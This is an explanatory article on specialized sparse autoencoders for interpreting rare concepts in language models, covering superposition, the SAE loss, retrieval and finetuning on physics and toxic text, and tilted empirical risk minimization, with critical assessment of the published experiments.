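# Specialized sparse autoencoders (SSAEs) for interpreting rare concepts in foundation models

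## Why general sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts

A specialized sparse autoencoder (SSAE) is a tool for finding what a language model represents internally about one narrow subject, such as physics or toxic language. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers inside it. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network then updates. The list at a given layer is the model's activation for that token. Since 2023, researchers have commonly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find which concepts an activation represents. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A general SAE, trained on broad text such as web pages, finds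 many common concepts but misses many rare ones. An SSAE is trained further on text about a single subject to try to capture those rare concepts.

### Superposition

Early attempts to interpret neural networks examined one neuron at a time, a neuron being a single number in one of the network's layers. This was difficult because the same neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping representations.

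A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If the model gives each concept its own direction and these directions can overlap slightly, it can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. Interference stays small when few concepts are present at once, as is the case in ordinary text. On this view, the units to interpret are directions, and the practical problem is to find them without knowing in advance what they represent.

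Some researchers now dispute the premise that neurons represent concepts in superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its original examples of superposition. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Both results concern neurons, but many SAEs read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers update. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition there.

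### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, the paper that proposed SSAEs, the encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}).$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix with $M$ rows, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and $b_{enc}$ is a vector of $M$ offsets. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

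$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Each of the $M$ columns of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, $f_i(x)$ is the amount of direction $i$ that goes into the sum, and $b_{dec}$ is a fixed offset. A feature is one such direction together with how strongly it is active on a given token. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over the training text:

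$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a positive number the researcher picks. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each token's activation with few features, but neither term specifies which concepts those features should represent. Muhamed and colleagues also fix every column of $W_{dec}$ at length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the columns to match.

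Two numbers summarize how well a trained SAE does. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Patched perplexity measures what the reconstruction leaves out. The researcher runs the language model, replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the later layers, and checks how well the model still predicts the next token. Lower perplexity is better. (Muhamed and colleagues define the measure as the average cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of the perplexity and ranks SAEs identically.) Using more features per token lets an SAE reconstruct more, so improving one measure tends to worsen the other. A fair comparison therefore holds L0 fixed, or varies $\lambda$ and plots one measure against the other.

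Patched perplexity, like the loss, is an average over tokens, so an SAE can score well on general text while missing nearly every rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues therefore evaluate SSAEs on held-out text from the subject of interest.

### How frequency decides which concepts get a feature

Suppose a concept shows up in the activation with strength $a$, along a direction that no existing feature covers. Without a feature for it, the SAE incurs a squared error of $a^2$ each time the concept occurs. With a feature active at level $f$, the cost is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ (provided that $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$). The saving per occurrence works out to $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. If the concept occurs on a share $p$ of all tokens, its feature lowers the average loss by

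$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2,$$

that is, by how often it fires times what it saves when it does.

In this invented example, an SAE has room for two more features, and there are five candidate concepts. The table shows each concept's occurrences per million tokens multiplied by how much a feature would reduce the loss at each occurrence, first for web text and then for physics text.

| Concept | Saved per occurrence | Occurrences, web | Total saved, web | Occurrences, physics | Total saved, physics |
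|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Football | 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Cooking | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Superconductivity | 6 | 10 | 60 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Spin glasses (disordered magnets) | 8 | 1 | 8 | 250 | 2,000 |

An SAE trained on web text uses its two features for prices and football. A superconductivity feature would reduce the loss twice as much per occurrence as the football feature, but football is 200 times as common, so the superconductivity feature would reduce the total loss only a hundredth as much. An SAE trained on physics text uses its two features for superconductivity and spin glasses instead, even though the language model and the size of the SAE are the same.

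Training on narrower text lowers the cutoff for rare concepts but doesn't remove it. In the example, even on physics text, a latent for spin glasses reduces the training loss only a sixth as much as one for superconductivity. If the SAE had one free latent instead of two, it would again leave out spin glasses.

Real training updates the weights after each batch of tokens rather than ranking candidates on a list. Because ReLU outputs zero for an inactive feature, a token changes a feature's encoder and direction only if the feature is active on it, so a rare concept provides few updates. The calculation also assumes that no other feature in the dictionary captures any of the concept. If existing features already capture part of it, a dedicated feature saves less than the formula gives, which further weakens the case for learning one.

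### Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. To check whether an SAE had a feature for a concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responded to, and a human judged whether the concept was the main subject of any explanation.

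The largest SAE lacked separate features for some concepts that Sonnet could recall. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, and could name tens of individual streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in that SAE.

To find what set the missing concepts apart, the team counted how often the words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in a proxy for the SAE's training data, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts per category. Frequent concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones mostly did not, though larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. A concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive features, meaning features that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. When the team rescaled the three SAEs' curves of feature probability against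 word frequency by the number of alive features, the curves roughly coincided.

Later work on rare concepts often cites an estimate based on this trend: an SAE needs about a billion alive features before it has one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. About 65% of the features in the 34-million SAE were dead, which left about 12 million alive, so the estimate extends the observed trend by a factor of about 80. Some of the features that a larger SAE gains divide existing concepts instead of representing new ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became eleven finer ones in the largest.

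A concept without its own feature may still survive in the SAE's reconstruction, because several broader features can together specify it. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would be enough to specify New York City. So although about 40% of the boroughs lacked a dedicated feature, the SAE did not necessarily lose all information about them. Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depended on its frequency in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's, because the two datasets were so similar. Finetuning an SAE on physics text changes only the concept's frequency in the SAE's data. If its frequency in the model's data is what matters, because the model itself represents rare concepts faintly, then specialized text should help less than the invented example suggests.

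Anthropic's interpretability team saw little hope of capturing every feature in Sonnet by widening the dictionary. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and expected that finding the rest would take much more compute than training the model had. They proposed looking for SAEs that need less compute, or that learn rare features from less data. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described the team's shift away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and toward nearer-term safety work. SSAEs are instead meant to cover one subject well, without capturing every feature in the model.

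### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Muhamed and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean features that exist in the model but fire too rarely for a general SAE to learn. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for all the variance in the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever the cause.

A missing feature leaves some variance unexplained, but missing features account for only part of the unexplained variance. In SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. The remaining nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they examined as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity. Since only the linear part shrinks with SAE size, they infer that the features an SAE has yet to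 learn are mostly in that part. They also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same passages as small ones.

An SSAE addresses dark matter in the sense of rare concepts that a general SAE misses. It could learn every rare concept in its subject and still have substantial reconstruction error, so claims that it lowers this error and that it captures more rare concepts need separate evidence.

### The proposal

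Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University proposed the SSAE in 2024. The project began while Muhamed was in MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a program that pairs newer researchers with mentors in AI safety. A version for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024 was titled *Decoding Dark Matter: Specialized Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Rare Concepts in LLMs*. They posted a preprint in November 2024 with "foundation models" in place of "LLMs" in the title, and the paper came out in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing. Unlike the workshop abstract, the published abstract mentions an experiment in which an SSAE helps remove a gender signal from a profession classifier.

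The method has four steps:

1. **Seed.** Collect a small sample of text from the subdomain, the narrow subject of interest.
2. **Retrieve.** Use the seed to search the language model's own pretraining corpus for much more text of the same kind, by shared words or by similarity of meaning.
3. **Finetune.** Take a general SAE and continue training it on the retrieved text, with the same loss as before.
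4. **Tilt (optional).** During finetuning, replace the plain average of the loss with one that gives the worst-reconstructed examples more weight, so that concepts rare even within the subdomain count for more.

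## Retrieving subdomain text and finetuning on it

A small seed is enough to show what a subdomain looks like, but not nearly enough to finetune an SAE on. In their physics experiment, Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, roughly the length of one paper. They expanded this about 1,500-fold, to 13.9 million tokens, by searching OpenWebText, a public collection of some 8 million web documents. The general SAE had also trained on OpenWebText, so retrieval makes physics more frequent in the training data without adding a new kind of text. How often a concept appears largely determines whether it gets a feature.

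### Choosing the text

The simplest way to search is by shared words. BM25, a standard ranking formula for search engines, treats the seed as a query $q$ and gives each document a score. In its usual form the score is

$$\sum_{w \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{n_w\,(k+1)}{n_w + k\,(1 - b + b\,\ell)}.$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length divided by the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that few documents contain, so a match on "superconductor" counts for more than a match on "energy". Each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long documents get no advantage from length alone. A page about disordered magnets scores zero if it uses none of the seed's words.

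Dense retrieval avoids that problem by comparing meanings. Muhamed and colleagues used Contriever, a neural network that maps passages with similar meanings to similar vectors, called embeddings. They embedded the seed and the candidate documents, then ranked the candidates by cosine similarity to the seed, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors $u$ and $v$ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

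Both methods measure resemblance to the seed, and neither takes the SAE into account. A passage can be plainly about physics and still teach the SAE nothing, because the SAE already reconstructs it well. TracIn, a 2020 method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples, estimates instead how much training on a passage would help. For a candidate passage $z$ and the seed $z'$, the score is

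$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L_w(z) \cdot \nabla L_w(z'),$$

where $L_w$ is the SAE loss and $w$ stands for the general SAE's weights before finetuning. The reason for the dot product is a short calculation. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with step size $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_w(z)$. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on the seed by $-\eta\, \nabla L_w(z) \cdot \nabla L_w(z')$. A large positive score therefore predicts that training on $z$ will lower the loss on the seed.

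The TracIn score depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, so a passage that the SAE reconstructs badly can outrank one that matches the seed more closely. TracIn also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a gradient for every candidate. Muhamed and colleagues therefore cut OpenWebText to 1% of its size with BM25 or dense retrieval, and used TracIn only to rerank what remained.

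### The physics and toxicity experiments

The general SAE in the physics experiment has 16,384 features and reads the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Muhamed and colleagues finetuned it for 1,000 steps on each selection of text, at eight values of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and averaged every curve over three training runs. At their batch size of 4,096 tokens, 1,000 steps cover about 4.1 million tokens, less than a third of the retrieved text. As a baseline, they also finetuned the general SAE on OpenWebText as a whole, so any advantage over it has to come from the choice of text rather than from extra training.

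The finetuned SAEs were tested on 4.8 million tokens of physics papers from arXiv, the same source as the seed, and on 700,000 tokens of physics questions and explanations written for training chatbots. The second set has a different format, so it helps show whether an SAE has learned about physics or only about the layout of physics papers. An appendix describes the 4.8 million tokens as the first five examples in the arXiv dataset. If that is right, the main test set is much narrower than its size suggests. The SAEs were scored by the area under the curve of patched perplexity between L0 values of 60 and 140, where a smaller area is better.

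On the arXiv papers, the two selections reranked with TracIn performed best, about equally well, followed by dense retrieval alone, BM25 alone and the baseline. Reranking improved dense retrieval only marginally but brought BM25 up to the same level, which suggests that the gradient score corrected much of what word matching got wrong. On the physics questions, BM25 alone did poorly, presumably because it had favored pages that share the vocabulary of research papers, and that vocabulary is less useful in another format.

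Muhamed and colleagues also tried skipping retrieval and training repeatedly on the seed. A run of 1,000 steps would go through the seed's 9,200 tokens about 445 times. Training this way improved the results on arXiv papers but worsened them on the physics questions, which suggests that the SAE was fitting the seed's template. Retrieval can be worth the extra work even when the seed is a perfect sample of the subject, because it supplies the same concepts in varied contexts.

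A second experiment, on toxic language, produced nearly the same ranking of methods. The team used a 4,072-token seed to retrieve 5.25 million tokens from OpenWebText, finetuned for 500 steps and tested on 3.4 million tokens of toxic text from the Pile, another large public corpus. Dense retrieval with TracIn came first, followed by dense retrieval alone, BM25 with TracIn, BM25 alone and the baseline. In both experiments, dense retrieval beat BM25, TracIn helped at least a little, and every selection method beat the baseline, which used no selection. Dense retrieval alone looks like the sensible default for building an SSAE, because reranking with TracIn adds little and takes much more computation.

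The sizes of the gaps are harder to determine because the paper plots these comparisons as curves and gives no table of the areas. The original code would make it easier to rerun the experiments. Muhamed and colleagues promised to release it on acceptance, but the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's archive, lists no code. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, links no models or datasets. The code may still be available elsewhere.

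All of these results also depend on the seed. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor or unrepresentative seed could produce an SSAE that misses relevant concepts or inherits the seed's biases, and they leave measuring the method's sensitivity to the seed for future work. The problem is worst for the rare concepts that SSAEs are meant to find. A concept that occurs 250 times per million tokens of physics text, like spin glasses in the invented example, would appear about twice in a 9,200-token seed. One that occurs ten times per million would most likely not appear at all, and retrieval could then find it only in passages that resemble the seed in some other way.

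### Counting rare tokens with the logit lens

Lower perplexity may not come from new features for rare concepts, so Muhamed and colleagues also tested for those concepts more directly. They used the logit lens, which interprets a feature by the output tokens that its direction makes more likely. A language model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies a feature's direction $d_i$ by the same matrix, and the highest entries of $W_U d_i$ correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes.

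The team took the top ten tokens for every feature. They grouped the tokens in the physics test papers by frequency and calculated the percentage of each group that appeared in at least one feature's top ten. At an L0 of 100, the SSAE trained with dense retrieval covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens than the baseline SAE. Many of the newly covered tokens were specific to physics. The toxicity SSAE showed a similar pattern.

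This is evidence that finetuning moved the SAE's directions toward the subject, but the measure counts tokens, and a concept may not have its own token. A feature for spin glasses could add nothing to the count, because "spin" and "glass" are both ordinary words. A feature that promoted a fragment of a physicist's surname would raise it. The lens also skips every layer between layer 12 and the output, and those layers may use the direction differently.

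The logit lens is also limited to the decoder's directions, while the encoder determines when a feature is active. Finetuning could therefore change which tokens a feature promotes without changing the text it is active on.

### Whether finetuned features are new

The appendix of Muhamed and colleagues' paper compares a few features before and after finetuning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the active features among the first ten or so in each SAE, based on the physics passages that activated them most. Of the six that were active in the general SAE, four had nearly the same description after finetuning: the digit "0" in scientific text, mathematical notation, commas in technical prose, and abbreviations in reference lists. One feature changed from punctuation marks to the word "by", and another from noun phrases to digits. A feature for academic and scientific writing was active only in the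 SSAE. The sample is tiny, and a language model can describe the same pattern in different words, but none of the descriptions mentions a rare physics concept.

Another project in the MATS program examined the question more systematically in 2024, on the same model and layer. It compared three ways to specialize an SAE on textbooks from a single subject, with 1 to 10 million tokens each:

- finetune the general SAE on the textbooks;
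- train a small SAE on them from scratch;
- freeze the general SAE and train a small one to reconstruct its errors, so that the two outputs add up to the activation.

The first two recovered slightly more of the language model's lost performance, but finetuning hardly changed the encoder. The finetuned features activated about as often on web text as the original ones and had the same top examples, so interpreting them would have produced the same descriptions. The features of the small SAE trained on errors activated less often on web text and were less similar to anything in the general SAE. In a blind comparison on mathematics and biology, two raters found them more specific to the subject than the features of the SAE trained from scratch.

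The project also called its error-trained design, which found the rarer features, a "specialized SAE", or SSAE. Muhamed and colleagues published a different design under that name, so the abbreviation has two meanings in this literature.

Both sets of findings can be true. Finetuning might shift many decoder directions slightly toward physics while barely changing the encoder. Reconstruction on physics text would then improve, lowering patched perplexity, and some rare physics tokens would enter the top ten of features that used to promote other tokens, raising the logit-lens count. Neither change requires a feature that responds to a rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues' activation counts are partly consistent with this explanation. The most common change from the baseline in how often a feature was active was about zero, though the distribution leaned toward increases. The two projects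 used different SAE designs and different text, so the encoder may have changed more in one than in the other. Comparing the encoder and the top examples before and after finetuning would show whether this explanation holds for the published SSAEs.

More recent work suggests that finetuning can make features easier to describe. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a person could check. They finetuned SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, on text from the detection task. A language model then described each feature, and the team scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other documents. They then trained a simple classifier on all the features, and again on only those whose descriptions scored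 above 0.7.

On test text from outside the training distribution, the classifier that used all features had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) of 88.9 with the original SAEs and 92.2 with the finetuned ones. Using only the well-described features lowered the score to 80.9 with the original SAEs but left it at 92.2 with the finetuned ones. On RAID, a separate benchmark, finetuning slightly lowered the score with all features, from 92.3 to 91.8, and raised it with only the well-described ones, from 89.8 to 91.7. Dugan and colleagues had 610,000 training documents for the task and did not need retrieval, so their result may not carry over to a run of 1,000 steps on retrieved web pages. It is still evidence that finetuning an SAE can change what its features are useful for.

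### What finetuning costs on other text

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) reused the idea of training a second SAE on the first one's errors, calling their method SAE Boost. They added 1,024 features this way to a general SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B and compared the result with ordinary finetuning on a billion tokens from each of three domains. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The original SAE scored 0.719 on general text.

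| Domain | Original SAE | SAE Boost | Full finetuning | Full finetuning, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |

Within each domain, full finetuning reconstructed the activations best, and it used fewer features per token than SAE Boost (50 against 61 on the UN debates). Outside the domain, it did much worse than the original SAE. The SAE finetuned on UN debates also became less sparse on general text (its L0 rose from 50 to 81). SAE Boost barely changed performance on general text because its extra features are rarely active there.

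A researcher who runs the SAE only on chemistry text, to study how a model handles chemistry, can ignore the loss on general text. The loss matters a lot to someone who wants to detect a rare concept anywhere, such as toxic language in ordinary conversations, because most of that text comes from outside the subdomain. One could keep both SAEs and switch between them, but that requires a way to recognize the subdomain first. The figures probably overstate the damage in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, since Koriagin and colleagues trained on more than 200 times as many tokens as 1,000 steps would cover.

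SAE Boost also needs a lot of training data. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the added features could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only beyond about 200 million tokens. The physics experiment retrieved 13.9 million. A few hundred million tokens may be hard to find for a subject rare enough to need a specialized SAE.

Koriagin and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which they added the 1,024 features that had changed most during full finetuning to the original SAE. On the UN debates, this raised explained variance only from 0.693 to 0.703, compared with 0.850 for full finetuning. The result fits better with many small adjustments across the whole dictionary than with a limited set of new features for the subject, because in the latter case the most altered features should have carried over much of the gain. The features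 that SAE Boost learned were further from the original ones. For example, the three features most similar to its "hydrogen chemistry" feature concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes.

### Training from scratch and filtering

A specialized SAE can also be trained without starting from a general one. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On this kind of text, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level and recovered more of the language model's performance. Some of their features were described as representing infectious mononucleosis or the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope features active on the same text included ones for the word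 "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

O'Neill and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction error a linear function of the activation could predict. Engels and colleagues associate this part of the error with features an SAE has yet to learn. It was smaller for the medical SAEs, so they probably learned directions that the general ones lacked. This is better evidence of new features than lower error alone. However, the team had put every question into one uniform format, and the advantage an SAE gains from training on that format may not extend to other text, such as doctors' notes. They also compared their SAEs with general ones that had not been finetuned, which shows that specializing helps but not whether training from scratch is better than finetuning.

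The option that takes the least compute is to select relevant features from an existing SAE without any training. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) searched large Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 65,000 features per layer, for features that represent biology. The search ran textbooks on biology, history and geology through the model. A feature was shortlisted if it was active often enough in the biology text, was more active there than in the other two books, or was concentrated in particular chapters. A second stage examined sample passages for each candidate and discarded those that did not clearly represent a biological concept. This filtering removes a general SAE's punctuation and formatting features and leaves performance on other text intact. But it can only select features the general SAE already has, so it suits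 subjects common enough in web text for a wide SAE to have learned them.

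## Training on the worst-reconstructed examples

Finetuning on physics text makes physics concepts common, but some, like spin glasses in the invented example, are still rare compared with others. The method's optional fourth step changes the loss rather than the text, so that a few badly reconstructed tokens can outweigh many well-reconstructed ones.

### The tilted loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization (ERM). Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed a more general version, TERM, for problems where a good average can hide bad results on some examples. Virginia Smith co-wrote both that paper and the one on SSAEs. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, TERM minimizes

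$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right),$$

where the researcher picks the number $t$, called the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the average loss. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. Negative tilts go the other way, toward the smallest. The formula itself is older than its use in machine learning, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) traces variants of it in statistics, optimization and information theory.

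Its effect on training is easiest to follow in the gradient, which is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses. Example $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j}}.$$

Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5:

| Tilt | Objective | Worst example's weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 33% |
| 1 | 3.67 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.86 | over 99.99% |
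| Limit | 5 | 100% |

Li and colleagues proved that, for a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, raising the tilt never increases the trained model's largest loss or decreases its average loss. The proof doesn't cover SAEs, but it is reasonable to expect the same trade-off in them.

In the invented example, leaving out superconductivity adds 6 to the loss on each of 2,000 tokens per million, and leaving out spin glasses adds 8 on each of 250. If those tokens are otherwise alike, an SAE with one free feature uses it for superconductivity at low tilts and switches to spin glasses at a tilt of about 1.04. It switches because leaving out spin glasses adds more loss per token, though their rarity still counts against them. If the 6 and the 8 were swapped, superconductivity would get the feature at every positive tilt.

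### Tilts of 500 and a billion

Muhamed and colleagues report results for two tilts, 500 and one billion. Li and colleagues had tuned positive tilts between 0.1 and 200. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the losses, because doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling the tilt.

Still, a tilt of 500 is large for a batch of 4,096 tokens. If the worst token's loss exceeds every other by 0.017, it supplies at least half of the gradient, and a lead of 0.026 raises its share to at least 99%. At a tilt of a billion, the lead needed for 99% is about 0.00000001, which is less than the rounding error of standard 32-bit arithmetic for losses near 1. A tilt of a billion therefore amounts to training on only the worst token in each batch. A run of 1,000 steps would process 4.1 million tokens, but almost all of the gradient would come from about 1,000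 of them.

Tilting can multiply a token's influence by up to 4,096, but only in batches where the token occurs. A concept that occurs ten times per million tokens appears in about one batch in 24, and the SAE learns nothing about it from the other batches, however strong the tilt.

The token with the highest loss in a batch also may not involve a rare concept. The loss includes the squared reconstruction error, so if one activation is twice as long as another and has the same relative error, its error counts four times as much. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict over 90% of the norm (the length) of an SAE's error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) rescales every activation to length one before computing the error, so length alone doesn't raise the loss. Muhamed and colleagues describe no such step. Their loss also includes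 the sparsity penalty, so a token that activates many features strongly can have a high loss even if its reconstruction is perfect.

Learning a new feature may not reduce a token's high loss either. Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error. If most of a token's error is nonlinear, the token could dominate many batches without adding a concept to the dictionary.

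A positive tilt also gives more weight to noise, such as garbled text in retrieved web pages. Li and colleagues used a negative tilt for corrupted data. In a test on predicting the activity of drug compounds, they replaced 80% of the target values with random numbers, and a tilt of −2 cut the error on clean test data from 4.74 to 1.68. They also describe a two-level version that applies one tilt between groups of examples and a separate tilt within each group. Training an SSAE this way could give more weight to badly reconstructed topics and less to odd tokens within each topic, but someone would first have to sort the text into topics.

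### The TinyStories experiment

Muhamed and colleagues first tried tilting on two general SAEs trained from scratch on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for simple children's stories. One SAE used the average loss, and the other used a tilt of one billion. Both had 64 features, read the residual stream at the seventh of eight layers, and were compared at an L0 of 16.

The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and a slightly higher average error, as the theory for simpler models would suggest. It also reconstructed rare tokens better and more evenly. This is the paper's most direct evidence for tilting, because it shows that the extra weight on high losses helped rare tokens in this model.

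The team also measured how widely the SAEs' directions spread out. In a principal component analysis, which finds the few axes that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, covering 90% of the variation took 40 axes for the tilted SAE and 21 for the untilted one. The cosine similarities between pairs of directions also had a smaller standard deviation in the tilted SAE (0.076 against 0.138). Muhamed and colleagues conclude that tilted SAEs cover a wider range of features. But 64 directions drawn at random in 64 dimensions would need about 33 axes and have a standard deviation of 0.125. Random directions would therefore also be more spread out than the untilted SAE's on both measures, so spread alone is weak evidence that the directions represent more concepts.

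The comparison with 64 dimensions makes sense because the model's activations have 64 numbers. The size of *IllaryiaStories-1M*, a finetuned copy of the same model, confirms this. Its parameter count of about 3.75 million matches the total for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the position embeddings and eight layers at a width of 64. At a width of 128, the vocabulary alone would take 6.4 million parameters.

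The dictionary thus has no more features than the space it describes has dimensions, although Muhamed and colleagues themselves define an SAE as having many more. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used 4,096 features for 512 dimensions on another model trained on TinyStories. The simple stories let Muhamed and colleagues interpret nearly every feature, but a dictionary this small can't separate concepts in superposition. With 16 of 64 features active, each token uses a quarter of the dictionary, compared with about 0.6% for the physics SAE at an L0 of 100. These conditions make broad features almost unavoidable, so it is hard to know whether a tilted SAE with a normal dictionary would have the same mix of features.

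Muhamed and colleagues describe a mix of features that specialize in rare concepts and features that cover a broad range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature and gave a score from 1 to 100 for the diversity of the text that activated it. The tilted SAE had more features at both ends of the scale. The printed examples give some reason to doubt the scores. A feature for the single word "an" got 65, which counts as high diversity on the scale, while one for words about food got 53. The broadest tilted feature, at 85, responded to "children's stories, simple narratives, and basic concepts in children's literature", which covers nearly everything in the dataset.

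Muhamed and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between precision and recall. They say that ordinary training produces specialized features that allow fine control but miss rare concepts, while tilting gives up some control for broader coverage. Their classifier experiment, which is about control, uses untilted SSAEs. They suggest using tilted SAEs for monitoring, by labeling the features associated with a rare danger in advance and investigating whenever one of them is strongly active. They argue that this would be better than watching for high reconstruction error, which doesn't distinguish one rare concept from another. The idea is sensible, and the tilted features did have stronger peak activations. But the paper doesn't include a test of how often the features detect a known rare concept or raise false alarms, so the terms "precision" and "recall" describe the features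 without measuring them.

### Tilted SSAEs on physics and toxic language

Training a large SAE from scratch takes a lot of compute, so for the physics and toxicity data Muhamed and colleagues applied the tilt only during finetuning, on the text from dense retrieval. They again used the logit lens to find which tokens the features promote. On both datasets, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered by tilted SSAEs than of those covered by the untilted one. The share grew with the tilt on physics, but on toxicity the curves for tilts of 500 and a billion overlapped, as one would expect if 500 was already close to the limit.

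The team scaled each curve to end at 1, so the curves show shares of the covered tokens rather than counts. Suppose an untilted SSAE covers 1,000 tokens, 200 of them rare, and a tilted one covers 500, 150 of them rare. The tilted curve would look better because 30% of its tokens are rare, compared with 20% for the untilted one, even though the tilted SSAE covers fewer rare tokens. The earlier comparison between dense retrieval and the baseline avoids this problem because it used the percentage of tokens covered at each frequency. The same plot for the tilted SSAEs would show whether they cover more rare tokens or only fewer common ones.

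The activation counts are similarly ambiguous. On the physics papers, many features were active less often in the tilted SSAEs than in the baseline, while some of the most active features became broader. The drop in activity was more pronounced at the higher tilt. Muhamed and colleagues interpret the less active features as specialized for rare concepts, and suggest that many of those concepts may be missing from the test papers. But a feature that finetuning had made useless would also be active less often. To distinguish the two, one could run the SSAE on passages that contain the rare concepts and check which of the less active features become active.

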